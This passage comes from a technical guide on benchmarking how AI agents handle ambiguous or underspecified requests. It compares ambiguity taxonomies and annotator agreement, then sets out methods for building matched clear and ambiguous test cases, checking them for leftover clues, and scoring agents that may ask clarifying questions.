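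A tester can add this distinction to any other scheme, and probably should, because the two forms affect agents differently. Huang and colleagues found that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. In an experiment with one model, Pu and colleagues found the opposite, with the agent succeeding less often when a vague phrase replaced a detail than when the detail was removed. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" can lead the agent to guess confidently, whereas omitting the detail may make it notice that something is missing.

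The two schemes also use the word "constraint" differently. Pu and colleagues include thresholds, periods and methods of calculation, while Huang and colleagues mean permissions, such as which files the agent may open or which actions need approval. A finding about constraints in one benchmark therefore doesn't apply to the other.

### The same request under each scheme

| Scheme | Metric gap | Temporal gap | Aggregation gap | Suits |
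|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Concept mapping, derived metrics, thresholds | Relative time windows, eras | Sum or count, total or average, bins, grouping level | Charts and data analysis |
| Zhu and colleagues | Boundary vagueness | Boundary vagueness | Granularity, and structure for words like "each" | Counting across documents |
| Wang and colleagues | Metric definition, recognition policy | Temporal scope | Entity scope, in part | Company filings |
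| Gomm and colleagues | Method | Period, or structure over time | Method, or structure by group | Auditing a set of questions |
| Pu and colleagues | Constraint, or context for house terms | Constraint | Constraint, or context for house rules | Long tasks with files and tools |
| Huang and colleagues | Goal | Context | Goal or context | Tasks with limits on what the agent may do |

The request "Which store did best last quarter?" left three choices open: gross or net sales, a calendar or fiscal quarter, and totals or averages per order. Meng and colleagues' scheme covers all three. Gross or net is a derived metric, the quarter is a relative time window, and the choice between totals and averages has its own type. However, they list "best" as a cue for a missing number of results, as in a request for "best products" that doesn't say how many. A tester who sorts requests by keyword would therefore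 mislabel this one, because the manager clearly wants one store but hasn't specified the measure.

*FinInteract*'s scheme puts the quarter under temporal scope, whose definition mentions fiscal and calendar years. The choice of sales figure is harder to place. "Best" seems to belong under metric definition, but Wang and colleagues list gross against net revenue under recognition policy, so two careful people could file the same gap differently. The scheme has no category for the choice between totals and averages per order. That choice changed the winner most often, yet a tester who relied on this scheme alone might never write a test case for it.

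Pu and colleagues' scheme classifies all three choices as constraints, so a report by main category would hide the differences between them. The subtypes restore some of the detail, with separate labels for time ranges and for methods. But each firm chooses when its year begins, so the quarter also involves missing context.

Huang and colleagues' scheme divides the choices differently. "Best" makes the goal ambiguous and "last quarter" makes the context ambiguous, but no word in the request refers to totals or averages, so that information is missing. An agent can notice the first two gaps by reading the sentence closely, but it has to think about the calculation to notice the third.

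Meng and colleagues' list is the best starting point for an agent that answers questions about data, with each gap also marked to show whether the information is ambiguous or missing. For an agent that edits files or sends messages, the list also needs Pu and colleagues' category for inputs and Huang and colleagues' category for permissions.

### Where the categories come from

Pu and colleagues based their classification on the kinds of missing information that made agents fail or produce different results in 33 tasks set in a simulated software company. This approach limits the classification to gaps that matter in practice, but it can't reveal gaps that the tasks never contained, and better agents may fail for other reasons.

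Wang and colleagues started from professional standards in accounting and disclosure. Standards include rare gaps that a short study of failures would miss, but they can also produce empty categories. Of *FinInteract*'s 173 questions, 94 mainly concern entity scope, 63 metric definition, 9 recognition policy, 7 temporal scope and none filing vintage. Similarly, the 85 test cases that Pu and colleagues kept from the simulated company include no context gaps. A list of categories is therefore evidence of coverage only if it comes with counts.

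User logs show what people leave out of their instructions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* took its three categories (scope, terminology and preferences) from researchers' conversations with an agent that searches the literature. Two people independently compared each user's first query with the final one and described what the user had added, then merged their descriptions by discussion. The categories reflect who the users were. Terminology is a large category because researchers often explore subjects whose technical terms they don't yet know. A store manager asking about sales may have less trouble with terminology than with definitions.

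*LEXARA* (Palani and Setlur, 2026) applies categories from linguistics to data analysts' requests. Ambiguity is *syntactic* if the sentence has two possible structures, *semantic* if a word could match several fields in the data, and *pragmatic* if the meaning depends on context. This scheme is the most useful one for conversations. One analyst asked for "only 2023 sales" and then for a comparison of East and West, expecting the year to carry over. The second request has a temporal gap only if the agent no longer has the first in its context.

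### How reliably people and models apply them

Cohen's κ (kappa) is a common measure of agreement between two people that corrects for matches expected by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Gomm and colleagues report a κ of 0.866 for the judgement that matters most here, whether a query is unambiguous. GPT-5 labelled the queries, and one data-science expert reviewed its labels on a sample of 148 and corrected any that were wrong. The scores on the individual parts of the scheme were:

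| Part of the scheme | Same label after review | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical intent | 100% | 1.000 |
| Domain | 96.0% | 0.911 |
| Entities | 95.3% | 0.895 |
| Method | 92.7% | 0.811 |
| Time | 88.7% | 0.732 |
| Unambiguous overall | 95.3% | 0.866 |

The scores are lowest for time and method, the parts that contain most metric, temporal and aggregation gaps. All the scores are probably too high, because the expert saw the model's label before deciding, and people tend to accept a plausible label.

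Gomm and colleagues chose this design after early trials in which annotators often disagreed because they knew different things about the subject, not because they judged the same facts differently. That is a fair reason to want an expert, but the disagreement is also informative. If one annotator knows a convention that settles a query and another doesn't, the agent's users will probably be divided too.

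The same paper does compare two people working independently, but on whether a query reveals inside knowledge of the data, such as a column name. They agreed on 80% of 145 queries. They would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so κ was only (0.80 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.53. κ between the model and each person was higher, at 0.70 and 0.60. These figures show how far agreement can fall when nobody sees a suggested answer first, but they don't measure how well people recognise ambiguity.

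*FinInteract* reports an agreement score of 0.85 on a related measure, Gwet's AC1, but this score doesn't measure agreement on its five categories. Two finance professionals checked whether each question was ambiguous and whether both of its answers were correct. A model had assigned the categories when it wrote the questions.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether models could label 492 ambiguous questions by type. The models did better on boundary vagueness than on structural ambiguity. The test left out granularity because such cases were relatively rare. An answer counted as correct if it included every true label, even if it also included false ones, so a model that always named all four available types would have scored 100% on accuracy.

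Classifying an ambiguity can help even when the labels are imperfect. In another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, models turned ambiguous questions into clear ones with the help of a simulated user. Human judges accepted more of the results when the model first classified the ambiguity. The gain ranged from 6.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini (69.3% to 75.8%) to 22 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash (45.3% to 67.3%).

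None of these scores measures whether two people would independently sort the same gaps into the same categories. A team that adopts a scheme can test this by having two colleagues separately label 50 of its own requests. Where they disagree, the definitions probably need revising.

### How common the gaps are

The log study in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* followed three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, for two weeks. It examined 203 cases in which a researcher received an answer and then reformulated the query. In 176 of them (87%), the final query contained information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences (such as the criteria for a comparison). The shares overlap because 21% lacked more than one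 kind of information.

The 87% comes only from conversations in which the user tried again, so it is not the share of all queries that are underspecified. People who were happy with the first answer had no reason to try again. An addition may also reflect a new question rather than a gap in the first query, for example when a researcher learns a technical term from the first answer and uses it in the next query. With only three people, one person's habits could shift the percentages considerably.

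Palani and Setlur observed more people for less time, asking 16 professional analysts to explore data with a commercial charting tool for 15 to 20 minutes. They collected 80 requests and describe 27 (34%) as ambiguous, but report pragmatic ambiguity in 37 (46%). These figures contradict each other if pragmatic ambiguity is a kind of ambiguity. A reasonable estimate is that a third to a half of this group's requests were ambiguous. The analysts came from a conference on visual analytics and were thinking aloud for a researcher, so they may have worded their requests more carefully than people do at work.

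In one case, an analyst asked for "profit over time" when the data contained only net revenue and cost. The tool plotted net revenue. The analyst pointed out that "profit" could have meant revenue minus cost, which the tool could have calculated.

Gomm and colleagues analysed the largest sample, drawing up to 500 queries from each of 15 datasets. Few of the queries were unambiguous, especially in DA-Eval and DA-Code, which test complex data analysis. Many queries specified the calculation but not the data. Most of the datasets nevertheless accept only one answer to each query.

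These queries come from benchmarks, however, and the standard was strict about missing context but lenient about time and aggregation. GPT-5 had to imagine a researcher with access to every table in the world and nobody to consult. "Highest-paid employees" fails that test because it names no company, but it would be clear to an agent connected to one company's payroll. The instructions also treat "last year" as specified and allow an unweighted average as a default, so ambiguities involving fiscal calendars and averages of averages would often be missed. The result shows that the datasets are poor tests of accuracy for an agent searching unknown data, but not how often a company's own agent will meet ambiguous queries.

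A benchmark's mix of gaps is even weaker evidence about users, because the designers chose it. Time windows and eras make up about a fifth of the gaps in *DV-World*, but temporal scope is the main category for only 4% of *FinInteract*'s questions. Yet confusion over periods caused most of the best agent's errors in Kim and Huang's test on company figures.

The mix of gaps in a test can change an agent's overall score. Suppose an agent handles 90% of metric gaps correctly but only 50% of temporal ones. It would score 86% on *FinInteract*'s 63 metric and 7 temporal questions, but 70% on an equal number of each. A tester can avoid this by reporting each category separately and weighting the results by how often each gap occurs in a random sample of the agent's real requests, including those that nobody reformulated.

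## Building ambiguous test cases and checking them

The easiest way to build an ambiguous test case is to start from a clear request and take something out. The tester knows the answer to the clear request, so they still have a reading to score against after the edit. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a task that the agent can do when the request is clear.
2. Find a phrase that fixes a choice, such as a measure, a period or a way of combining records.
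3. Edit the phrase so that it no longer fixes the choice.
4. Check that the edited request has at least two plausible readings, that they lead to different results, and that the rest of the task is unchanged.
5. Keep the clear and edited versions as a matched pair, with the same scorer for both.

Take a clear version of the two-store request: "Which store had the higher total gross sales from 1 February to 30 April 2026?" The answer is South, with $115,000 against North's $90,000. The scorer should check both totals as well as the name, because an agent that guesses has an even chance of naming the right store. Small edits to this request have very different effects:

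| Edit | Result | Usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the dates with "last quarter" | North wins the calendar quarter and South wins the fiscal quarter | Yes |
| Delete the dates | The request now seems to cover every month in the table, and North wins by $150,000 to $145,000 | No, this is a different clear question |
| Delete "gross" | South wins on both gross and net sales | No, the gap doesn't change the winner |
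| Replace the dates with "in the relevant period" | The period is open, but few managers would write this | Doubtful |

Even "last quarter" is not ambiguous enough to use as a test if the sales table has a column that labels February to April "Q1 FY2026", because the agent can see there which quarters the company uses. A tester who expects the agent to ask a clarifying question would then wrongly mark it down for using the table instead.

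### Choosing the task and the phrase

If an agent fails the clear version of a task, its failure on the ambiguous version is weak evidence of how it handles ambiguity. Pu and colleagues therefore started from tasks that agents could already complete. From MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, they kept the 222 tasks that each of three models completed at least once in three attempts. They applied a similar rule to SWE-Bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark, and also required a minimum number of software tests per task, which cut the benchmark from 731 tasks to 100.

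The rule was too strict for TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company, where agents fully completed only 7 of the 33 tasks considered. Pu and colleagues instead kept 13 tasks on which the models passed at least half of the intermediate checkpoints on average. This makes the results harder to interpret, because an agent may fail an edited task that it couldn't have finished in its original form.

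To find phrases worth editing, they had a model, Gemini 3 Flash, split each prompt into short segments and give each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. *Criticality* is the damage done if the agent uses the wrong value, from 0 for a cosmetic difference to 1 for failure. *Guessability* is how easily the agent could recover the right value, from 0 for impossible to 1 for obvious. The two scores combine into a priority:

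priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, since the agent fails without it and can't guess it. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. In the store request, "2026" would have a priority of 0. The wrong year would ruin the answer, but anyone who asks in May 2026 about February to April obviously means that year.

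These scores are a model's estimates. A model given only the store request would probably rate "gross" as critical, because the choice between gross and net sales often matters. The figures show that it doesn't matter here. The priority score is reasonable for deciding what to edit first, but the tester still has to check the edit's effect.

### Editing the phrase and running agents on the result

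Pu and colleagues tried three kinds of edit: deleting the segment, replacing it with vague language, or replacing it with a generic phrase. One of their tasks asks for a spreadsheet with headers in a particular colour and centred cells:

| Version | Header colour | Cell alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "skyblue (#87CEEB)" | "horizontally centered" |
| Deleted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
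| Vague | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered" |
| Generic | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned" |

These versions leave out different amounts of detail, but they also differ in whether they imply that the user has a particular color in mind. "A specific shade of blue" implies that the user does, so an agent has good reason to ask which shade. "An appropriate color" sounds like permission to choose, and the user would probably accept any sensible color, so it is hard to justify failing an agent for picking one other than the test expects.

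The next step was to run agents on the edited tasks and sort the tasks by what happened. Each run ends in a *terminal state*, which is the list of checkpoints passed and failed. If *n* is the number of runs, *c* the number that succeed and *k* the number of distinct terminal states, the labels are:

| Label | Condition | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | *c* = 0 | The agent always fails without the detail |
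| Divergent | *c* > 0 and *k* > 1 | The outcome varies from run to run |
| Benign | *c* > 0 and *k* = 1 | The agent reliably works out the detail |
| New task | *c* = 0 and *k* = 1, and a model judges that every run completed the edited task | The edit created a different valid task |

For example, three runs with the checkpoint results (pass, pass), (pass, pass) and (pass, fail) have *c* = 2 and *k* = 2, so the variant is divergent. A variant with *c* = 0 and *k* = 1 meets the numerical conditions for both outcome-critical and new task, so the procedure needs a judge to tell them apart.

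Deleting segments from the 13 office tasks produced 233 variants, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks. Pu and colleagues discarded the new tasks and selected 40 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and all 15 benign variants for the final test. The benign variants are worth keeping because they show whether an agent asks for details it could have worked out.

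Pu and colleagues discard edits that create a new task, because the result no longer contains a gap. If an edit turns "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" into "Find me all users", an agent that lists everyone has done what the user asked, but the original scorer would fail it for including people over 34.

Running agents tests the effect of an edit directly, which a person can't do by reading the prompt. But the labels also depend on the agent.

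With only three runs, chance affects the label. If a gap has two readings and the agent picks one at random each time, it picks wrongly in all three runs with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8, and rightly in all three with the same probability. So out of eight such gaps, on average one would be labelled outcome-critical, one benign and six divergent, although all eight are equally ambiguous.

An agent that always interprets a phrase the same way causes the opposite problem. If it always takes "last quarter" to mean the calendar quarter, the same variant is benign when the tester intended the calendar quarter but makes the agent fail every time when the tester intended the fiscal one. The variant could even look like a new task, because every run gives the same answer. Pu and colleagues guard against this by telling the judge to reject any run that relies on an assumption the prompt doesn't state,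 so they keep the variant only if the judge notices the assumption.

A label from one agent may not hold for another. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants without help, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them. A team that changes its model should therefore repeat this step.

Finally, some tasks are hard even with complete instructions. Models' success rates were only 45% to 63% on the complete versions of the office tasks behind the outcome-critical variants, so the models may have failed some of those variants for reasons unrelated to the missing detail. This problem is much smaller for MCP-Atlas, where the corresponding rates were at least 87%.

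### Why vague wording can mislead more than deletion

Pu and colleagues made all three kinds of edit to the same office tasks and ran Gemini 3 Flash on the results. The last column gives the share of variants on which at least one of three runs succeeded:

| Edit | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign | New task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 146 | 54 | 15 | 18 | 29.6% |
| Vague | 173 | 39 | 5 | 12 | 19.2% |
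| Generic | 151 | 54 | 10 | 18 | 27.5% |

Of the variants made with vague wording, 76% were outcome-critical, compared with 63% for deletion and 65% for generic wording. This fits the suggestion that a phrase like "the file" can lead an agent to guess confidently, while a deletion is easier to notice.

The grammar supports this explanation. "The file" implies that there is one particular file and that the listener can identify it, so an agent that finds a plausible file has no obvious reason to keep looking. If the prompt is to calculate earnings, with no mention of a file, the agent has to search for the data and may come across several candidates.

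The experiment doesn't test the explanation, though. The labels describe what happens when the agent goes without the missing detail, so noticing the gap could help only by making the agent search more carefully, not by leading it to ask the user. Alternatively, deletion may let the agent fall back on an ordinary default that is sometimes right, whereas a vague phrase leads it to something specific. The result also comes from one model and 13 original tasks, and Huang and colleagues found the opposite in their own tests.

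A tester should use both kinds of edit because they can test different things. In the store request, the vague phrase "last quarter" tests whether the agent notices that a familiar expression has two meanings. Deleting the dates would test whether the agent notices that the request doesn't specify a period, but only if the table made it unlikely that the manager wanted every month, for instance because the data went back ten years.

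### Hiding the target or the metric

For *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser and colleagues edited the data as well as the prompt. They took 51 of the tasks from DSBench, a collection of modelling problems from the machine-learning competition website Kaggle. In one of them, the agent predicts how many bicycles people will hire each hour. The original prompt and sample answer file both identify the table's "count" column as the target.

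To hide the target, they renamed this column "val_1" and added a decoy column named "val_2". They also dropped the separate columns for casual and registered riders, replaced the names of the weather and calendar columns with codes such as "f_01", and changed "predicted count" in the prompt to "predicted value". The agent now sees two columns it could sensibly predict. The scorer still compares the agent's predictions with the true counts.

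A column of random numbers would be a poor decoy, because an agent could discover that nothing in the table predicts it. Stoisser and colleagues instead built each decoy from the data:

1. Take the columns least correlated with the true target, put them on a common scale and add them up, so that each row has a score.
2. Sort the true target's values and assign them to the rows in order of score, with the smallest value going to the lowest score.
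3. Add noise until a standard model can predict the decoy about as well as the true target.

Four invented rows show the effect of the first two steps:

| Row | True target | Score | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 30 |
| B | 40 | −1.0 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 2.0 | 40 |
| D | 30 | 0.1 | 20 |

Both columns contain 10, 20, 30 and 40 in different orders, so they have the same average, range and distribution. The researchers add noise because the decoy is derived directly from other columns and would usually be suspiciously easy to predict without it. For categories, they swap some labels between random pairs of rows. For numbers, they add random amounts and then repeat the sorting step, which restores the original set of values.

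The matching worked well for most tasks. Stoisser and colleagues measured how well a model predicted each column in rows it had not trained on, and aimed for the two scores to differ by at most 0.02. They achieved this in 29 of the 51 tasks, and the difference was at most 0.10 in 44. The largest difference among the other seven was about 0.30, which is enough for an agent to tell that the columns behave differently, but not which one the user wants.

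Hiding the evaluation metric takes less work because only the prompt changes. The other 61 tasks come from MLE-bench, another set of Kaggle competitions. In one task, the agent has to detect cacti in aerial photographs. The original prompt gives the metric as the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the predictions rank photographs with a cactus above those without. The edited prompt refers only to "a standard evaluation procedure for this task".

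The instructions still specify what to predict and which columns to submit, but not whether to submit probabilities or yes/no labels. This matters because labels discard most of the ranking. If two photographs have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, both become "yes", and the score can no longer reflect the difference between them.

Each edited task then had to pass a four-item checklist, applied by a model and by human reviewers:

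- **Plausible alternatives:** the task has at least two reasonable readings.
- **Ambiguity preservation:** those readings remain plausible after a look at both the prompt and the data.
- **Decision relevance:** settling the ambiguity would change something a competent solver does.
- **Task preservation:** the edit removed only what was needed to create the gap.

The checklist also determines which readings belong to *C(o)*, the set of readings that task *o* admits. Stoisser and colleagues write each reading as θ = (*T*, *M*), where *T* is the target and *M* the metric. The original task *o*\* has only the intended reading, so *C(o\*)* = {θ\*}, while the edited task *o* must have |*C(o)*| > 1. Reviewers therefore judge whether a case is ambiguous, and the notation doesn't make their judgement more certain.

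*Ambig-DS* screened 149 tasks and kept 112. It rejected the others for reasons such as leftover clues to the target, a metric that was still obvious from the answer format, and alternative metrics that wouldn't have changed the solver's choices.

### Searching for leftover clues

Clues to a deleted instruction can remain in unedited parts of the task. In one of Pu and colleagues' examples, the agent has to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates. The edit deletes that instruction, and the agent is expected to ask what calculation to perform. But the prompt still specifies a file named "april-payroll.xlsx" with a column headed "Total Earnings". A capable agent can infer the calculation from that, so it shouldn't lose marks for not asking.

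The model that checked *Ambig-DS* tasks was given a list of clues and had to quote any it found. For hidden targets, the list included the target's name, synonyms such as "rentals per hour", original column names and any hint that there were two candidates. For hidden metrics, it included phrases such as "predict a probability" and words like "minimize", which reveal whether lower scores are better. Requiring quotations is a good idea because a person can check one in seconds.

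Stoisser and colleagues also compared three models' decisions with the final human-reviewed ones. The models agreed with the decision to keep or reject a task in 80% to 85% of cases, but a model that approved every task would have agreed in about 75%, because the researchers kept about that share of the tasks they screened. The lowest agreement on any check was 71%, for GPT-5.4 on decision relevance. Models are useful for finding leaked phrases, but a person still needs to decide whether a gap matters.

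A more direct check is to try to guess the hidden answer. Stoisser and colleagues tried to pick the true target in each of the 51 tasks using six methods, which included comparing the columns' distributions, fitting predictive models and asking language models. The methods were right 49% to 63% of the time, and all the 95% confidence intervals included the 50% expected from guessing. But with only 51 tasks, the intervals are about 26 percentage points wide, so a modest leak is still possible.

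The names do give a small clue. Stoisser and colleagues randomised which column became "val_1", but by chance it was the true target in 31 of the 51 tasks. An agent that always chose "val_1" would be right 61% of the time, more often than five of their six methods. A tester can avoid this by giving each name to the true target in exactly half of the tasks.

Agents can also recognize data from their training, because Kaggle's competitions are public. In the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash guessed that "val_1" and "val_2" were the original columns for casual and registered riders, and added them to get the total. The guess was wrong, since "val_1" was already the total, but it showed that renaming the columns hadn't hidden the data's source. Private data or newly written tasks would reduce this problem.

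### Calculating which missing facts matter

Both pipelines rely on judgement or trial runs to find out whether a gap matters, but for some tasks a tester can calculate this. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning problems such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The agent has a request and incomplete records, while a human or simulated operator knows further facts, such as a road closure. Because each problem has a precise mathematical form, a program called a solver can find the best plan with or without each fact.

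The *loss* of a plan is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. If *h* is a missing fact, the agent faces two possible problems, one with *h* and one without it, and must choose a single plan *x*. The value of knowing *h* is the *regret*:

Δ(*h*) = min over *x* of max{loss of *x* without *h*, loss of *x* with *h*}

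The solver picks the plan whose worse outcome is least bad. The remaining loss is how much worse the result could still be because *h* is unknown.

For example, suppose a delivery costs $100 by the main road, which may be closed, and $120 by a detour. Taking the main road has a loss of 0 if it is open and 1 if it is closed. Taking the detour has a loss of (120 − 100) ÷ 100 = 0.2 if the main road is open and 0 if it is closed. The detour is the safer plan, so the regret is 0.2. If the detour also cost $100, the regret would be 0 and the agent wouldn't need to ask whether the main road is open.

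A fact can affect the result without affecting the decision. In one Ask2Decide task, the agent chooses a blend of ingredients for sweets, and the best possible profit at today's prices is $2,800. Using the outdated price of glucose syrup raises that figure to $3,250 but doesn't change the best blend, so the regret is 0. The price of maltose does change the best blend and has a regret of 0.093. A tester who compared only the profits would wrongly count the glucose syrup price as worth asking about too.

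The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate it twice, once for an agent that knows only the records and once for an agent that also knows all the other missing facts. In a task about shared rides, a vehicle's early return time has a regret of 0.353 when the agent knows only the records, but only 0.007 when it knows the other missing facts. The regret for a 25-minute limit on rides instead rises from 0 to 0.141.

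The same applies to the two stores. If naming the wrong store has a loss of 1 and the manager means total gross sales, the choice of quarter has a regret of 1, because whichever store the agent names could be wrong. If the manager means total net sales, the regret is 0, because South has higher net sales in both quarters. An agent that first asks which kind of sales the manager means may not need to ask about the quarter.

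Tang and colleagues also include *twins*, missing facts that resemble ones that matter but don't change the best plan. In the shared-ride task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affects the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline does not. Of the 235 missing facts in the benchmark, 95 are twins. They are a harder test of over-asking than a fully specified request, because an agent must think about the plan to tell a twin from a fact that matters.

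As a last check, the solver looks for plans that are best under incomplete information and still best once every fact is known. If it finds one, an agent could succeed without asking anything, so the task doesn't test what it should.

Other benchmarks use looser standards. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) counts a question as correct only if it recovers a business fact that can change how the agent formulates the problem. A question about the price of glucose syrup would count, even though the price makes no difference to the blend. *QuestBench* (2025) uses reasoning problems with one fact missing, so it is clear what the agent needs to ask, but every missing fact matters by design.

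Regret measures only the worst case, so a fact that is almost certainly false counts as much as one that is probably true. Tang and colleagues also count any regret above 0 as relevant, even 0.0032, or about a third of one percent. Few people would want to be interrupted for that, so a tester should set a higher threshold. The method also works only on problems a solver can handle, which excludes tasks like writing a report.

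For questions about data, however, the tester can easily do the equivalent by running a query for each reading, as with the eight readings of the store request, and seeing which gaps change the answer.

### Making the request sound human

An edited request can pass every other check and still be one that nobody would write. Pu and colleagues deleted the alignment from their spreadsheet task, which left "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". An agent could reasonably suspect a typing error or a test, so its response would be weak evidence of how it treats an ordinary vague request.

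*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested whether a model could tell machine-written vague queries from researchers' real first attempts. GPT-5.4 mini rewrote the final versions of 176 queries from the paper's log study, removing scope, terminology or preferences where present, to produce 486 vague queries. GPT-4o was then shown each of these alongside the same researcher's real first attempt and asked which one a machine had written. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing.

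The paper concludes that the edited queries are reasonably similar to real ones, which seems fair but should not be overstated. Guessing would almost never reach 58% accuracy in 486 independent comparisons, so GPT-4o probably detected some difference. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better. Above all, the test measures style, and a query can sound human but still leave out something that people rarely forget to mention.

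The authors used the same method on three existing benchmarks and checked the results by hand. They revised 6% of the new queries to make them sound more natural and 8% because technical terms were still too clear. The terminology prompt may explain some of the 8%, since it told the model to simplify "proper nouns", and many technical terms aren't proper nouns.

Their manual check covered whether the edit removed the right information, kept everything else and read naturally, but not whether it created a different valid question. One original query was which countries adopted home delivery of HIV drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic. Removing the mention of the pandemic leaves a broader question that can still be answered, but an agent that answers it well could lose marks for not concentrating on the pandemic. Some of the drop in scores on queries without scope may therefore come from agents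 answering the question they received.

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three edits to each of 750 programming problems: removing the goal, removing technical requirements, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Three senior engineers then judged whether each request was impossible to solve without assumptions and whether it resembled something a user would write. About 12% had to be rewritten or discarded.

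Two experts also rated the naturalness of 50 of the edited requests and a set of real questions from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, without knowing which were which. The edited requests averaged 4.12 out of 5 and the real questions 4.25, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Li and colleagues say this confirms that their requests are realistic. But people on Stack Overflow are writing to strangers and have reason to explain themselves, so their questions may be more complete than the instructions a programmer gives to an agent.

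A team that already has an agent in use can avoid most of this by taking vague requests from its own logs. Someone who knows the business, ideally the person who sent the request, then writes the clear version. This takes more time than starting with a clear request and making it vague, but the vague wording comes from real users. The tester still has to check that the clear version is what the user meant at the time, not an idea they had after seeing the first answer.

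### Keeping the pair and choosing the intended reading

The clear version stays in the test because it shows what the agent can do without the gap. A score of 40% on ambiguous requests means one thing if the agent gets 95% on the clear versions and another if it gets 45%. The clear version also reveals over-asking, since the agent has everything it needs. For the store request, a complete record would look like this:

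| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clear request | "Which store had the higher total gross sales from 1 February to 30 April 2026?" |
| Ambiguous request | "Which store had the higher total gross sales last quarter?" |
| Removed detail | The dates |
| Intended reading | February to April: South, $115,000 against $90,000 |
| Other reading | January to March: North, $120,000 against $105,000 |
| Expected question | Which dates, or which calendar, does "last quarter" refer to? |
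| Checked for clues | Column names, file names, documentation, earlier messages |

Ambiguous variants made from the same clear task aren't independent. Pu and colleagues' 85 office variants come from only 13 tasks, so one unusual task could affect many results. It is safer to average the results within each task first, then across tasks.

Stoisser and colleagues say the "intended reading" in the record serves only for scoring. Once the dates are gone, nothing in the request favours February to April, so it seems arbitrary to call an agent wrong for choosing January to March. But they expect the agent to ask, not to recover a reading that the request doesn't contain. An agent fails, by committing an *unflagged misframing*, if it acts on a different reading from the intended one without asking for clarification.

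This is a good defence of the test as a measure of whether agents ask. It works less well for the drop in scores when an agent has nobody to ask. The agent can disclose its assumption, but it can only guess which reading the scorer will use, so its score depends partly on whether its habits match the tester's choice. An agent that always uses the calendar quarter would fail the store test as recorded above, but would pass if the tester had started from January to March, even though it behaves the same way in both cases.

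A tester can remove this effect by building the pair twice, once from each reading. Both versions have the same ambiguous request, but one expects the fiscal quarter and the other the calendar quarter. An agent that silently picks a reading gets exactly half of them right, whichever reading it favors, and can only do better by finding out what the manager meant.

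## Giving the agent someone to ask and scoring the result

A matched pair shows how far an agent's score falls when a request becomes ambiguous, but not whether the agent could have avoided the fall by asking. To find out, Stoisser and colleagues run every task under three conditions:

- *Clear*: the agent gets the original task.
- *Ambiguous*: the agent gets the edited task and has nobody to ask.
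- *Ask*: the agent gets the edited task and may put one question to a program that knows the missing fact.

The *score lost to ambiguity* is the average score in the clear condition minus the average in the ambiguous condition. The *score recovered by asking* is the average in the ask condition minus the average in the ambiguous condition. Here are four invented tasks, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Task | Clear | Ambiguous | Ask |
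|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The agent loses 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35 to ambiguity and recovers 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 by asking, which is 57% of the loss. In task A the agent happened to choose the intended reading, so it had nothing to recover. Task C accounts for all of the remaining 0.15. The score there would be the same whether the agent asked nothing, asked about something else or ignored the answer.

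A fourth condition, in which every ambiguity is resolved in advance, helps to separate these failures. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues, 2026) tests this condition, using one model to ask questions and another to write the database query. On one dataset, the second model wrote the right query 26.3% of the time without questions, 66.7% with the first model's questions and 86.2% with all the answers supplied, so better questions could have added up to 19.5 percentage points. On another dataset, the three scores were close together because the queries were too hard for the second model even with all the answers, but a tester without the fourth condition might have blamed the questions.

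The wording of the invitation to ask also affects the result. Pu and colleagues tell the agent that the task "may be missing critical information", so their ask condition measures what an agent does after a warning. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the prompt described a user sitting beside it, waiting to help, but 124 when it described a busy executive. Testers should use the prompt that the agent will have in real use and publish it with the scores.

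### What the simulated user knows

Few teams can have a person answer questions in thousands of runs, so a language model usually plays the user. The test designer has to decide what information to give this model and which questions it should answer.

Stoisser and colleagues give the simulated user the narrowest job. The agent may look through the data, but before it builds any models it must write either one question of up to 50 words or "NONE". If the edit hid the target, the simulated user can name the correct column, but only if the agent asks. If the edit hid the metric, it can also say whether higher scores are better and whether to submit probabilities or labels. It answers requests for code or modelling advice with a fixed refusal. Stoisser and colleagues call this program an oracle and don't present it as a realistic user. They use it to test whether the missing fact is enough to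 restore the score.

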